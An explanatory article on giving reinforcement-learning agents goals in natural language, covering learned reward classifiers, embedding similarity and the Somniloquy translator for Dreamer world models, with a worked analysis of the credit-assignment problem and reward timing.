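# Specifying reinforcement learning goals in natural language and the credit-assignment problem they create

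## What it means to give a reinforcement learner a goal in words

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a numerical score. In most applications a programmer writes the rule that produces the reward, or the agent's surroundings supply it, as a video game does with its points. Researchers have also built agents whose reward comes from a goal in ordinary language. A person writes a sentence, and a second program checks whether what happened fits it. This can save the programmer a lot of work, but it also makes the old credit-assignment problem harder, which is to work out which of an agent's many earlier actions deserve credit for a reward.

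### States, rewards and returns

An agent in a small grid room with a few coloured objects on the floor might have the goal "go to the red key". It reaches the goal when it stands in a cell next to the key and faces it. The task comes from BabyAI, a suite of grid worlds for studying language instructions. *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language* (Barker and Leonetti, 2026) used it to test one kind of language-derived reward.

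The *state* is the full situation at one moment, including where every object is, where the agent is and which way it faces. The agent usually receives only an *observation*, a partial and sometimes noisy view, such as the few cells in front of it. Two corners of the room can look identical, so the agent needs some memory of what came before to tell them apart. At each step it takes an *action* (turn, or step forward), which it chooses using its *policy*, usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action.

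After each action comes a reward $r_t$, which in this task could be 1 on reaching the key and 0 at every other step. Training tries to raise the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example with $\gamma = 0.99$, where a reward of 1 contributes 0.86 to the return if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Discounting therefore favours the shorter path to the key, but only slightly at this setting.

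The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state under the agent's current policy. A cell two steps from the key has a high value for a competent agent and a much lower one for an agent that still moves at random.

Many agents learn with an *actor-critic* method, which trains two networks: an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates values. Suppose the critic's estimate for some cell is 0.5, the agent turns left there, and the return turns out to be 0.9. Because the return is 0.4 higher than the estimate, the algorithm makes a left turn in that cell more probable and moves the critic's estimate up towards 0.9. If the return had been 0.2, the algorithm would have made the left turn less probable. The update doesn't test whether the left turn caused the good result. Any action that comes before a better-than-expected return becomes more probable, and the method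 relies on many repetitions to average out the increases for actions that didn't help.

### Why programmers cannot write a reward for every sentence

An *extrinsic reward* is one that the environment or its designer supplies for the task itself. For the red key, the designer can write this reward in a few lines of code, because the simulator stores the coordinates of the key and the agent. But if the agent should accept any sentence a person might write, the designer has to program a full interpreter of the instruction language that can compare every admissible instruction with every possible state, as Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*.

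Bahdanau and colleagues give the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks". The L may stand anywhere on the grid and in any orientation, and blue blocks may lie around it in any pattern, so a huge number of different states satisfy the instruction. Even plain spatial words need to be defined, since it is unclear whether a block in the top right corner is "above" a block in the bottom left. For their grid world, the researchers defined "above" as immediately above, a choice they describe as arbitrary. That settled the matter for a formal grammar of 990 instructions, but nobody can settle every such ambiguity in English this way.

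Language can enter a reinforcement learning system at two points that are easy to confuse. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) treats them under separate headings. In instruction following, the policy network receives the sentence along with the observation, so one policy can serve many instructions. The reward may still come from hand-written code. In the other use, a program uses the sentence to determine the reward for a given state or stretch of behaviour.

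An instruction can be an input to the policy, the basis for the reward, or both. Bahdanau and colleagues fed the instruction to the policy and also computed the reward from it. Barker and Leonetti trained a separate policy for each goal, so the words "go to the red key" affected the agent only through the reward. Using the instruction to compute the reward is riskier, because if the instruction is misinterpreted, the agent learns to do the wrong thing.

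### Agents that train inside a world model

In one important family of agents, a goal sentence has to be checked against the predictions of a learned *world model* rather than an image or a simulator state. A world model is a network that predicts what will follow from the agent's actions, and the agent practises inside it. The idea is several years old, and the survey *Sensor-Driven World Models for Embodied Intelligence* traces its deep-learning form to David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who trained agents entirely inside a learned model and then moved the policies to the real environment.

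The best-known current example is Dreamer. In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) ran its third version on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still treats Dreamer as representative of the approach.

Dreamer represents the situation at each moment as a *latent state*, a vector of numbers with two parts. One part, $h_t$, is a running memory that the model updates from the previous latent state and the previous action. The other part, $z_t$, is a sample from a set of discrete categories and captures what the current observation adds. While the agent is acting, an encoder network computes $z_t$ from the observation and the memory. A second network learns to predict $z_t$ from the memory alone. Once those predictions are good, the model can run without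 observations. It predicts the next latent state, the policy picks an action, and the two steps repeat. The resulting sequence of latent states and actions is an *imagined rollout*.

Hafner and colleagues start these rollouts from moments in the agent's stored experience and use a prediction horizon of 16 steps, with a discount factor of 0.997. The actor and critic learn from the rollouts much as described above, using the critic's estimate for any reward beyond the horizon. The policy can improve at walking from the north wall to the key even if the agent has never made that walk.

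An agent that learns from imagined states needs a reward for each one, but no environment is present to supply it. The standard design trains another network, the reward predictor, on the extrinsic rewards in the agent's past experience to estimate the reward for any latent state. A reward derived from language can replace that predictor. But a latent state is a list of unlabeled numbers, and nobody can tell by reading it whether it represents an agent in front of a red key. Another component has to connect the numbers to the words.

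### Three ways to turn a sentence into reward

One approach trains a classifier to output the probability that a state satisfies an instruction. Bahdanau and colleagues trained theirs on positive and negative examples. The positive examples were instructions paired with states in which someone had already carried them out. For negative examples, they used states the agent had recently visited, assuming it had failed. The agent received a reward of 1 at every step where the classifier's output exceeded 0.5.

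The assumption that the agent's states are failures becomes less accurate as the agent improves, because more of those states are successes. The classifier then learns to reject correct states, and the policy gets worse. The remedy was to rank the agent's states by the classifier's score and discard the highest-scoring ones as probable successes. Training stayed stable when only the lowest-scoring quarter were kept as negatives. With larger shares, learning was faster at first but deteriorated after 100 to 200 million steps.

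With that fix, the agent succeeded in 99.5% of episodes on the spatial instructions. An agent trained on the programmed reward, with an additional reward-prediction task, reached 99.9%. So training with a learned judge can work almost as well as training with a programmed reward, at least in a small grid world with a formal grammar. But it takes many examples. With 8,000, the success rate was only 60%, and the best performance required more than 100,000.

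Another approach needs no examples of the particular task. It relies on *embeddings*, vectors that a network assigns to words, sentences or images so that items with related meanings get similar vectors. As Luketina and colleagues explain, "scorpion" and "spider" end up close together because they turn up in similar contexts, near words such as "venomous". Vision-language models, trained on pictures and text together, extend this to images, so that a picture and a sentence that fits it receive similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two. With $\phi(s)$ for the embedding of the state (as an image) and $\psi(g)$ for the embedding of the goal sentence, it is

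$$\mathrm{sim}(s,g) = \frac{\phi(s)^{\top}\psi(g)}{\|\phi(s)\|\,\|\psi(g)\|}$$

The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. The goal "go to the red key" has the vector (1, 0). An image with the key straight ahead might have the vector (0.8, 0.6), which gives a similarity of 0.8. An image of the blue ball might have the vector (0.6, 0.8), which gives 0.6.

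In the toy example, the agent gets a graded signal long before it succeeds, which helps when success is rare. But it also gets a fair amount of reward for standing in front of the wrong object, and no particular score indicates that the task is complete.

A single image may also not show whether a goal has been met. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of the Minecraft instruction "shear the sheep to obtain wool", whose completion is hard to determine from one moment of the game. MineCLIP, a reward model for Minecraft, therefore compares the goal with the last several frames of video. Other researchers apply the same idea inside world models by mapping latent states and goal sentences into a shared embedding space. The policy then learns to reach the latent state closest to the goal.

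The remaining approach first describes the state in words. A *narrator*, which may be a program, a person or a model, describes a stretch of experience, and a test then decides whether the description *entails* the goal, meaning that if the description is true, the agent must have reached the goal. For example, "The agent passed the blue ball and went to the red key" entails the goal of going to the red key, but "The agent turned towards the red key" does not. Barker and Leonetti apply this approach to imagined rollouts, using a network that learns from a narrator's descriptions to translate latent states into English.

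The answer is still yes or no, as with the judge of success, but a person can read the description to see why the agent was rewarded. The reward is only as good as the description and the test that compares it with the goal. A very simple test checks whether the description contains the goal's exact words. If the goal is "go to the red key", this test would wrongly accept "the agent did not go to the red key", so it is safe only if the designer controls how the narrator phrases things. Sentence similarity scores, or a large language model as the judge, allow freer wording but introduce their own errors.

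### The credit-assignment problem

Even if the system can always tell whether the agent went to the red key, it still has to attach the reward to some step, and the agent still has to learn which of its actions helped it get there.

Minsky (1961) named this difficulty the credit-assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. A game of chess ends in a win or a loss, but the result depends on a vast number of internal decisions. Minsky asked whether, if there were a million decisions, each could receive a millionth of the credit. He answered that this works only where the decisions are nearly independent of one another, and that systems of that kind solve problems poorly.

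Minsky's cautionary example was R. M. Friedberg's program for learning to write other programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them, and after a success made each instruction more likely to appear again in the same place. On very simple problems, it took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky thought this was because the program credited instructions individually, when success depended on groups of them working together.

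*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) later made the question more precise, defining the problem as learning how much an action influences an outcome from limited experience. It gives the example of a small grid where the agent has two options at every square, but only the first choice determines whether it will reach the reward. The later moves also come before the reward but have no effect on whether the agent reaches it. An actor-critic agent has to discover this from repeated trials, because a single successful run doesn't show whether its middle steps mattered.

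Stating a goal in words adds a difficulty because the words don't specify when to give the reward. When a programmer writes an extrinsic reward for the red key, the code also fixes the timing. The simulator can give the reward on the move that brings the agent face to face with the key, and can end the episode there. The sentence "go to the red key" only gives a condition that should come true.

Suppose that in a 16-step rollout the agent reaches the red key at step 5 and then drifts over to the blue ball. A description of the whole rollout will correctly state that the agent went to the red key. If the system checks that description and gives the reward at the last step, the update can reinforce the drift towards the ball as well as the walk to the key. If it rewards every step where the agent is facing the key, as the judge of success does, an agent that stays put receives more reward than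 one that arrives and moves on, although the goal's wording doesn't require staying. Giving the reward once, at step 5, avoids both results, but to find that step the system has to check the description repeatedly as the rollout unfolds.

Even a reward given at exactly the right moment doesn't settle Minsky's question of which earlier steps deserve credit. The agent may have spun around twice on its way to the key, or it may have started the rollout already facing the key, in which case the goal sentence was true before the agent acted.

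## Rewarding imagined states whose description matches the goal

Barker and Leonetti built a system that generates a new description of an imagined rollout after every step, in order to find the step at which the agent reaches its goal. They named it Somniloquy, meaning sleep talking, because planning inside Dreamer's world model is called dreaming. The system adds one network to Dreamer, a translator that turns a sequence of latent states into an English sentence.

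Barker and Leonetti also wanted people to be able to learn, before an agent acts, what it expects to happen. In one of their examples, a household robot plans to carry a glass of red wine through a newly carpeted room, and its owner would like the chance to send it through the hallway instead. A list of planned actions isn't enough, because an action such as "Wipe the table" doesn't show whether the robot expects to find anything on the table or what it would do with it. The latent states contain those expectations, and a program that can describe them in words can also compare the description with a goal.

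### How the translator learns

Somniloquy takes its latent states from the third version of Dreamer. Each one joins the running memory $h_t$ to the sampled categories $z_t$. Whether those numbers contain enough to support a sentence depends on what the world model has to predict during training. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, train it to reduce three losses, which are measures of error:

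- The *prediction loss* is high when the model fails to reconstruct the observation from the latent state, or fails to predict the reward or the *continuation flag* $c_t$. The flag is 1 while the episode goes on and 0 when it ends.
- The *dynamics loss* trains the network that guesses $z_t$ from memory alone to agree with the encoder, which has access to the observation.
- The *representation loss* measures the same disagreement but adjusts the encoder, so that its output becomes easier to guess.

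If the encoder ignored the observation, its output would be perfectly predictable but useless. Hafner and colleagues therefore give the representation loss a weight of only 0.1, against 1 for the others, and stop applying it and the dynamics loss once they are low. Because the model has to reconstruct what the agent sees, the latent state must record a red key when one is in view, but the losses don't determine which numbers in the state record it.

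The translator is a transformer, the type of network behind most machine translation, and it treats the latent states as the foreign language. A simple linear layer first converts each latent state into a vector of fixed size. An encoder then turns the whole sequence into a new sequence of vectors, and a decoder generates the sentence one word at a time:

$$l_n \sim T_{\text{dec}}\left(l_n \mid \epsilon_{0:M},\ l_{<n}\right)$$

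Here $\epsilon_{0:M}$ stands for the encoder's output for $M$ latent states, and $l_{<n}$ for the words so far. The decoder assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary and samples the next word $l_n$ from those probabilities. The vocabulary contains only the words that the narrator can produce.

Barker and Leonetti wrote a narrator for each environment to supply the training text. Each narrator is a set of rules that turns the simulator's record of where everything is into a sentence. In the BabyAI room, the sentence describes which objects, if any, the agent went to and whether it moved. The researchers used rules instead of a person or a vision-language model to make the experiment easier. The narrator is used only during training, and the world model never receives the simulator's record as an input, so a trained agent could in principle run where no such record exists.

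As the agent acts, the program stores its observations and actions, along with the simulator states the narrator needs. It then samples stretches of this experience, computes their latent states, cuts them into pieces of length $M$ and runs the narrator on each piece. The translator's loss is the *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability the decoder gave each correct word, summed over the sentence. If the correct word is "red", it adds about 0.11 to the loss when the decoder gave it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 when the probability was 0.1.

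Barker and Leonetti add this to Dreamer's losses:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_{\text{pred}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \beta_{\text{dyn}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{dyn}} + \beta_{\text{rep}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{rep}} + \beta_{\text{trans}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{trans}}$$

They set $\beta_{\text{trans}}$ to 10, which brings the translation loss to about the size of the reconstruction loss. By default, the translation loss adjusts both the world model and the translator, so the latent states themselves become easier to put into words. In a second version, it adjusts only the translator, which then works with the latent states Dreamer would have learned without the translation loss.

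### How well the translations match events

Latent states have no reference descriptions, so Barker and Leonetti tested the translations against what happened next. The agent planned 16 steps inside the world model, and the translator described the plan. The agent then carried out the plan in the simulator, and the narrator described the result. They scored how closely the two descriptions agreed, repeating this throughout 15 episodes at each test.

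The score was BLEU-4, a standard measure in machine translation. It compares two texts by the share of sequences of one to four words they have in common, and it ranges from 0 to 1. The researchers used it in two simulators. Crafter is a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which the agent gathers resources and makes tools. AI2-THOR simulates a realistic three-dimensional home, where the agent worked in a kitchen and earned a reward the first time it picked up each object.

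In Crafter the translations scored high throughout training, even while the latent states and the policy were still changing. In AI2-THOR they also scored well by the end, but their scores were lower and more variable earlier in training. Barker and Leonetti plot these results as curves over five runs and don't give the numbers in the text. Each Crafter run used a single generated world for all of its episodes, so we can't tell from the scores how well the translator would work in an unfamiliar one.

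A high BLEU score is also weaker evidence that a reward is correct than that a summary is readable. If the correct description is "the agent moved and went to the red key" and the translation has "blue" in place of "red", eight of the nine words and six of the eight adjacent word pairs still match, and the BLEU-4 score is 0.75. A person reading the translation would get most of the story right, but a reward that depends on the key's colour would be wrong whenever this error occurred.

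Letting the translation loss shape the latent states made no significant difference to the agent's returns in Crafter. In AI2-THOR it seemed to give higher and steadier returns than Dreamer's ordinary latent states, but slightly lower translation scores. Barker and Leonetti suggest that the scores were lower because a more successful agent reaches more kinds of state, which the model must learn to describe. They leave testing this to further work. The gain in returns is promising but tentative, since each condition had only five runs.

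Comparing one plan with one outcome doesn't work in an environment that involves chance, because even a perfect model will often imagine a different outcome from the one that occurs. So the researchers built a grid world with teleporters that send the agent to one of several places at random. From each starting state they generated 30 imagined plans, translated them all, and counted how often each destination came up. They compared these frequencies with the true probabilities using the *total variation distance*:

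$$\mathrm{TVD}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

If a teleporter has two equally likely exits and the translations split 60 to 40 between them, the distance is 0.1. Barker and Leonetti found that the translations captured the true probabilities "somewhat accurately". Some of the remaining distance must come from the small sample, because 30 draws from a perfect model with two equally likely exits would still give an average distance of about 0.07. More exits would increase that average.

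The rest could come from the world model or the translator, and none of these tests can separate the two. Suppose the translation describes the robot picking up a mug, but in the simulator it misses. The world model may have predicted a successful grasp, which the translator described correctly, or it may have predicted the miss, which the translator described incorrectly. The score is the same either way, but more experience of grasping would help with a faulty prediction, while more text would help with a faulty description. Barker and Leonetti name this ambiguity as one of the main limitations of their work. Dreamer can decode its latent states back into images, so a person could compare some of those images with the sentences, although the decoder also makes errors.

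### From a translated rollout to a reward

To turn translations into a reward, Barker and Leonetti had to decide when a translation implies the goal and which latent state should then receive the reward. They compare the idea to earlier work on text generation that used textual entailment as a reward. They test entailment with the simple method described earlier, checking whether the translation contains the goal's exact words. This is adequate here because they also wrote the narrator.

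The reward goes to the first state at which the description so far contains the goal. With $f$ for the translator, $g$ for the goal and $\models$ for "entails", the formula is

$$R(s_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } f(s_{0:t+1}) \models g \ \text{ and } \ f(s_{0:t}) \not\models g \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The notation $s_{0:t+1}$ covers the states from $s_0$ through $s_t$. If the agent comes to face the red key at step 5, the translation of steps 0 to 4 should contain only the movement, and the translation of steps 0 to 5 should also contain the visit to the key. The state at step 5 gets a reward of 1 and every other state gets 0.

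The program trains the policy on this reward entirely inside the frozen world model. It uses the current policy to generate a batch of imagined rollouts from a starting state, then sets every reward to 0 and every continuation flag to 1. For each rollout, it translates the first state, then the first two, then the first three, and so on until the goal's words appear. It sets the reward at that step to 1 and the continuation flags from there to the end of the rollout to 0, so that the learning algorithm treats the episode as over. After processing the whole batch, it updates the policy by Dreamer's usual method.

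The formula and the procedure give the same rewards as long as the translator is consistent. If the translator omitted the key from its description at step 8 and included it again at step 9, the formula would give a second reward, but the procedure would not, because it stops checking after the first success.

Checking after every step gives the translator more chances to make a mistake. A 31-step rollout can need 31 translations instead of one at the end, and a single translation that wrongly matches the goal is enough to give the reward and end the rollout. If the translator wrongly produced the goal's words in 1% of its translations, and the errors were independent, about 27% of unsuccessful 31-step rollouts would earn a false positive reward. In practice the errors would probably cluster, since neighbouring translations describe almost the same events, so the true figure would be lower.

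This kind of reward suits goals that require the agent to change something. But a goal like "stay away from the blue ball" is already met at the first step, so the agent would collect its reward before doing anything.

### The comparison in BabyAI

Barker and Leonetti tested the reward on BabyAI's GoToLocal task. Farama Foundation's *Go To Local* describes the standard version as a single room without doors, where every goal has the form "go to the red key", with six colours and three types of object. The episode ends when the agent reaches the object or runs out of time. The standard reward falls from 1 towards 0.1 as the agent uses up its steps, so arriving halfway through the allotted time earns 0.55.

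The researchers removed the reward and the episode ending, along with the networks Dreamer normally uses to predict rewards and continuation flags. The agent then took 50,000 random steps in one fixed room while the world model and translator learned from the results. The largest room that the Farama Foundation lists is eight cells wide, which allows at most 256 combinations of position and direction. Fifty thousand steps would cover each combination almost 200 times on average, so random movement provided many examples of arriving at every object. It would be much less useful in a large environment, where an agent might never reach the goal by chance.

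The researchers then froze the model and trained new policies from scratch to reach the red key, the blue ball, the green ball and the purple box. Each policy had 500 updates on rollouts of 31 steps. They repeated this with three different rewards.

| Reward | How the method recognises success | Which state gets the reward | Does the imagined episode end on arrival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-arrival | It translates the rollout so far after each step | The first state at which the translation contains the goal | Yes |
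| End-of-horizon | It translates the whole rollout once | The last state | Barker and Leonetti do not say |
| Extrinsic | It uses a network trained on true labels for the goal | Any state that the network takes for a success | Barker and Leonetti do not say |

For the extrinsic reward, the researchers marked which of the 50,000 recorded steps were ones where the agent had actually reached the goal object. They then used these labels to train a separate reward predictor for each goal. This gave the agent correct information about success that the language-based methods had to get through the translator.

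Inside the world model, policies trained on the first-arrival reward learned about as well as those trained on the extrinsic reward, for all four goals. Policies trained on the end-of-horizon reward learned worse. Barker and Leonetti attribute this to the reward crediting states that played no part in reaching the goal, such as those in which the agent wandered after reaching the key.

But the difference disappeared when the researchers tested the policies in the real room with a limit of 31 steps. All three rewards produced policies with a 100% success rate on every goal after only 100 updates.

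The agreement between the first-arrival and extrinsic rewards is the more secure of the two findings. Both methods used the same frozen model and the same experience, and the experiment detected no loss in the one that relied on English. But a moderate weakness in either method would probably not have shown up, because every method solved the task within a fifth of the training time. Each test in the room also consisted of only ten episodes, and a policy that succeeds 90% of the time would pass all ten in about a third of such tests.

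Taken at face value, the curves show that the end-of-horizon reward slowed learning inside the model but didn't stop the agent from learning the task. The real-room result doesn't rule out a delay during the first 100 updates. So the experiment supports a claim about the speed or steadiness of learning in a small room, but it doesn't show an agent failing to learn a task because its reward came at the end.

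The success curves also may not be comparable. Barker and Leonetti measured success inside the model by the average reward, and they describe the curves as success rates according to the different reward functions. If each curve uses its own method's reward, a first-arrival policy counts as successful when any one of up to 31 translations contains the goal, while an end-of-horizon policy counts as successful only when the translation of the full rollout does. A translator that sometimes left out an early event when describing 31 steps at once would then lower the end-of-horizon curve even if the policy went straight to the key every time.

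Nobody knows whether it did so. The translation tests in the other environments all used 16-step plans, and Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that they didn't vary the length. They report no translation scores for BabyAI. Scoring every policy's imagined rollouts with the same first-arrival check would have removed the problem, as would plotting success in the real room at short intervals during the first 100 updates.

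### Whether timing or termination made the difference

The first-arrival method also differs from a plain end-of-horizon reward by giving the reward as soon as the agent arrives and ending the imagined episode there. Either change could help the agent learn.

Dreamer's formula for the return shows what ending the episode does. In Hafner and colleagues' 2023 account, the return at each imagined step is

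$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, c_t\, F_t$$

where $F_t$ stands for everything still to come, a weighted average of the critic's estimate and the return calculated from the later imagined steps. When the continuation flag $c_t$ is 0, the second term drops out and the return is just the reward at that step. If the agent reaches the key at step 5, the return there is exactly 1. Whatever it does from step 6 onwards has no influence on the returns of the steps before.

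Dreamer's second version, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), also multiplies each step's contribution to the actor's and critic's losses by the accumulated discount. This discount drops to zero once the model predicts that the episode has ended, so later steps have no effect on the policy. If Somniloquy's policy update works the same way, a drift towards the blue ball after step 5 gets neither credit nor blame.

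If the end-of-horizon rollouts continued for all 31 steps, the reward would arrive 25 steps later, and such a delay slows learning by itself. But the update would also include 25 actions that the first-arrival method leaves out. Measuring how much of the damage came from the delay would require running both kinds of rollout to the end and changing only which step gets the reward.

Barker and Leonetti write that the methods differed only in how they assigned rewards. If that means all three handled the end of the episode the same way, it is hard to reconcile with the rest of their account. If the end-of-horizon rollouts also ended on arrival, they would have stopped before the reward came. In the example, the return at step 5 would be 0, and earlier steps would get only what the critic's estimates contributed. Almost nothing would have taught the agent to approach the key, yet it reached a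 100% success rate. If none of the rollouts ended on arrival, the first-arrival method didn't match its published procedure.

The most likely explanation is that the first-arrival episodes ended on arrival and the end-of-horizon episodes did not. If so, the experiment changed both when the reward was given and when the episode ended. Barker and Leonetti's explanation in terms of misplaced credit is then plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. This may not matter much to someone building such a system, because there's seldom a reason to make one change without the other, but it matters for estimating how harmful a late reward is.

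In the extrinsic baseline, too, a reward predictor that recognises the sight of the red key could give a reward at every step the agent stays in front of it. An agent that arrived at step 5 and stood still would then collect 26 rewards in a rollout, while an agent rewarded only on first arrival would collect one. The published success rates are on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that something limited each rollout to a single reward, but the main text doesn't explain what.

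### What the narrator contributes

As Barker and Leonetti emphasise, their method needs no reward from the environment, but the information about success still comes from the simulator. To produce "go to the red key" at the right time, the narrator's rules must detect when the agent is next to the key and facing it. A programmer who can write that rule can write the extrinsic reward for the same goal with very little extra work.

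Somniloquy reduces the work of adding new goals. One narrator that can describe the six colours and three types of object covers all 18 GoToLocal goals, whereas the extrinsic baseline needed new labels and a new reward predictor for each. After training, a person can type a different goal, and a new policy can learn it inside the frozen model without further labels or experience. For one or two goals, ordinary code takes less work, but Somniloquy becomes more worthwhile as the number of goals grows.

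The narrator must be able to describe the goal, and exact matching also requires the goal to use the narrator's wording. A paraphrase such as "Walk over to the red key" never appears in a translation, so the agent would receive no reward. The same would happen with "stand between the key and the ball" unless someone had written a rule for it. More text from the same narrator wouldn't help. A similarity score or a language model judge would handle differences in wording, but neither could recover an event that the narrator had left out of the training text.

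A narrator without access to the simulator would extend the method to environments where no such record exists, but it would also make mistakes, and the translator would learn them. The experiments don't test this, because their rule-based narrator has perfect information and makes no errors of perception. The good result in BabyAI therefore shows how well the approach can work with nearly ideal text.

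Another weakness is that the translator is trained on latent states that the encoder computed from real observations, while in an imagined rollout there are no observations and a network has to predict $z_t$. The dynamics loss keeps the two kinds of latent state similar in situations that the agent has often experienced. But a policy that learns inside the model can reach situations where the predictions are poor, and any latent states there that happen to produce the goal's words will earn a reward. This evidently wasn't a serious problem in a room that the agent had already explored hundreds of times, since the tests in the real room would have exposed it.

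Everything took place in that one room, so the agent never faced a different layout or an unfamiliar combination of colour and object, although BabyAI was designed largely to test that kind of generalisation. Every goal was within 31 steps of the start. In a longer task, Dreamer would normally start its rollouts partway through past experience, and a description of such a rollout would leave out whatever the agent did earlier. The system would then need some other record of whether the agent had already been to the key.

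### Other ways to judge an imagined plan

Researchers have also used descriptions of latent states to choose between plans instead of training a policy. *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian et al., 2025) introduces FOREWARN, a method for robots that have learned from human demonstrations. Such a robot may have learned to pick up a mug either by the handle or with its gripper inside the cup, and may put its gripper inside even when the mug contains a guest's water. FOREWARN samples several plans from the robot's existing policy and uses a Dreamer world model to predict the latent states each would lead to. A vision-language model then describes the predicted outcomes in words and selects the plan that best fits the request.

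Wu and colleagues freeze the world model and fine-tune an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to interpret its latent states, whereas Barker and Leonetti train a far smaller translator together with the world model. The large model has general knowledge that a translator limited to the narrator's vocabulary can't have, such as that people don't want a gripper in their drink. On physical robots, FOREWARN performed more than 30% better than the original policy and about 40% better than alternatives in which a vision-language model had to predict and judge the outcome in a single step.

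FOREWARN also avoids the question of which step should get the reward, because it ranks complete plans and needs only one evaluation of each. However, the robot never gets better at producing plans. If none of the sampled plans is good, FOREWARN can only select the least bad. A policy trained with Somniloquy's reward starts with no skill and has to discover the right actions, so it needs the reward at a useful moment.

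Other systems do without the intermediate sentence. GenRL, DLLM and FOUNDER train policies in latent world models. The first two compute rewards from the similarity between embeddings, while FOUNDER translates the task into a goal state and bases the reward on the predicted number of steps needed to reach it. *Verify2Act* (2026) uses a specially trained critic for robot planning. A vision-language model proposes several sequences of actions, such as picking up and inserting a part, and a world model predicts the image features that would result from each. The critic then scores each predicted sequence directly against the goal sentence. The goal can be in ordinary language because no exact string has to appear. But if the critic scores a bad plan above a better one, there's no description of the imagined outcome that a person could read to find out why.

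## Mathematical analysis of when the reward should arrive

Barker and Leonetti's experiment doesn't separate the effect of a late reward from the effect of ending the rollout, but we can work out a good deal from the definition of the return, using one rollout, a discount factor and the step at which the agent reaches the key.

### One rollout under three reward rules

Suppose a rollout has 31 states, numbered 0 to 30, as in the BabyAI experiment, and the agent reaches the red key at step 5, 10 or 20. The discount factor is 0.99, chosen for illustration. The table gives the return from the start under three rules.

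| Which states get a reward of 1 | Arrival at step 5 | Arrival at step 10 | Arrival at step 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the first state at the key | 0.951 | 0.904 | 0.818 |
| Only state 30, if the agent has been to the key | 0.740 | 0.740 | 0.740 |
| Every state from the arrival onwards | 21.9 | 17.2 | 8.6 |

A first-arrival reward at step $t$ adds $0.99^t$ to the starting return, so an earlier arrival is worth more. An end-of-horizon reward always adds $0.99^{30}$, or about 0.740, so arriving earlier does not increase the return.

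Hurrying can still help if it makes the agent less likely to run out of time, because the expected return under the end-of-horizon rule is 0.740 times the probability of reaching the key within the rollout. Barker and Leonetti's test in the real room measured the same probability, so a slow policy could score 100%.

The two rules can also favour different policies. Suppose one policy reaches the key at step 5 in 90% of rollouts and otherwise fails, while another always reaches it at step 20. The first-arrival rule gives the fast policy 0.856 and the reliable one 0.818. The end-of-horizon rule favours the reliable policy, giving the fast one 0.666 and the reliable one 0.740. Someone who cares only about success before a deadline might reasonably prefer the end-of-horizon rule, at least as a statement of what they want. Dreamer's usual discount factor of 0.997 would make speed matter less.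 The three first-arrival returns would be 0.985, 0.970 and 0.942, against 0.914 for a reward at the end.

The rules differ more in which steps they credit. If the agent reaches the key at step 10, the end-of-horizon rule gives the ten states before the arrival returns of 0.740 to 0.810. The twenty states after it, in which the agent wanders, have higher returns, from 0.826 to 1, because they are closer to the reward. Under the first-arrival rule, the states before the arrival have returns of 0.904 to 0.990, and the later ones have none.

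### Why the later credit cancels out on average

This looks as if it should teach the agent to wander, but in the simplest learning method it doesn't. A *policy gradient* method adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ directly, and its basic form, REINFORCE, changes them after each rollout in proportion to

$$\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the policy gave to the action it took. Moving the parameters along the gradient of its logarithm, the *score function*, makes that action more probable, and the return $G_t$ sets the size of the move.

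If we average the score function over the actions the policy might take in a state, weighted by their probabilities, the result is zero:

$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The action probabilities add up to 1, so raising one lowers the others, and the gradient of the chosen action's log-probability averages to zero. Once the agent has been to the key, the end-of-horizon reward will arrive whatever the agent does next, so the return at step $t$ is $0.99^{30-t}$ for every action. Multiplying the gradient by this constant leaves its average at zero. The update after any single rollout makes the agent's wandering in that rollout more probable, but over many rollouts the updates reinforce every possible way of wandering, and the changes cancel.

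The effects of the later actions usually don't cancel within a single rollout. Suppose the policy turns or steps forward with equal probability, and a single parameter controls its tendency to turn in every state. Each turn then changes the parameter by 0.5 times the return, and each step forward changes it by −0.5 times the return. If the agent reaches the key at step 10, the twenty later actions together change the parameter by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation about 2.0, while the action that brought the agent to the key contributes only about 0.4. Averaging over 100 such rollouts reduces the standard deviation to 0.2, so learning still works but needs more data.

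The noise matters less if each state has its own parameters, because the random changes then affect only states the agent visits after reaching the key. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so changes due to wandering can also alter how the agent approaches the key.

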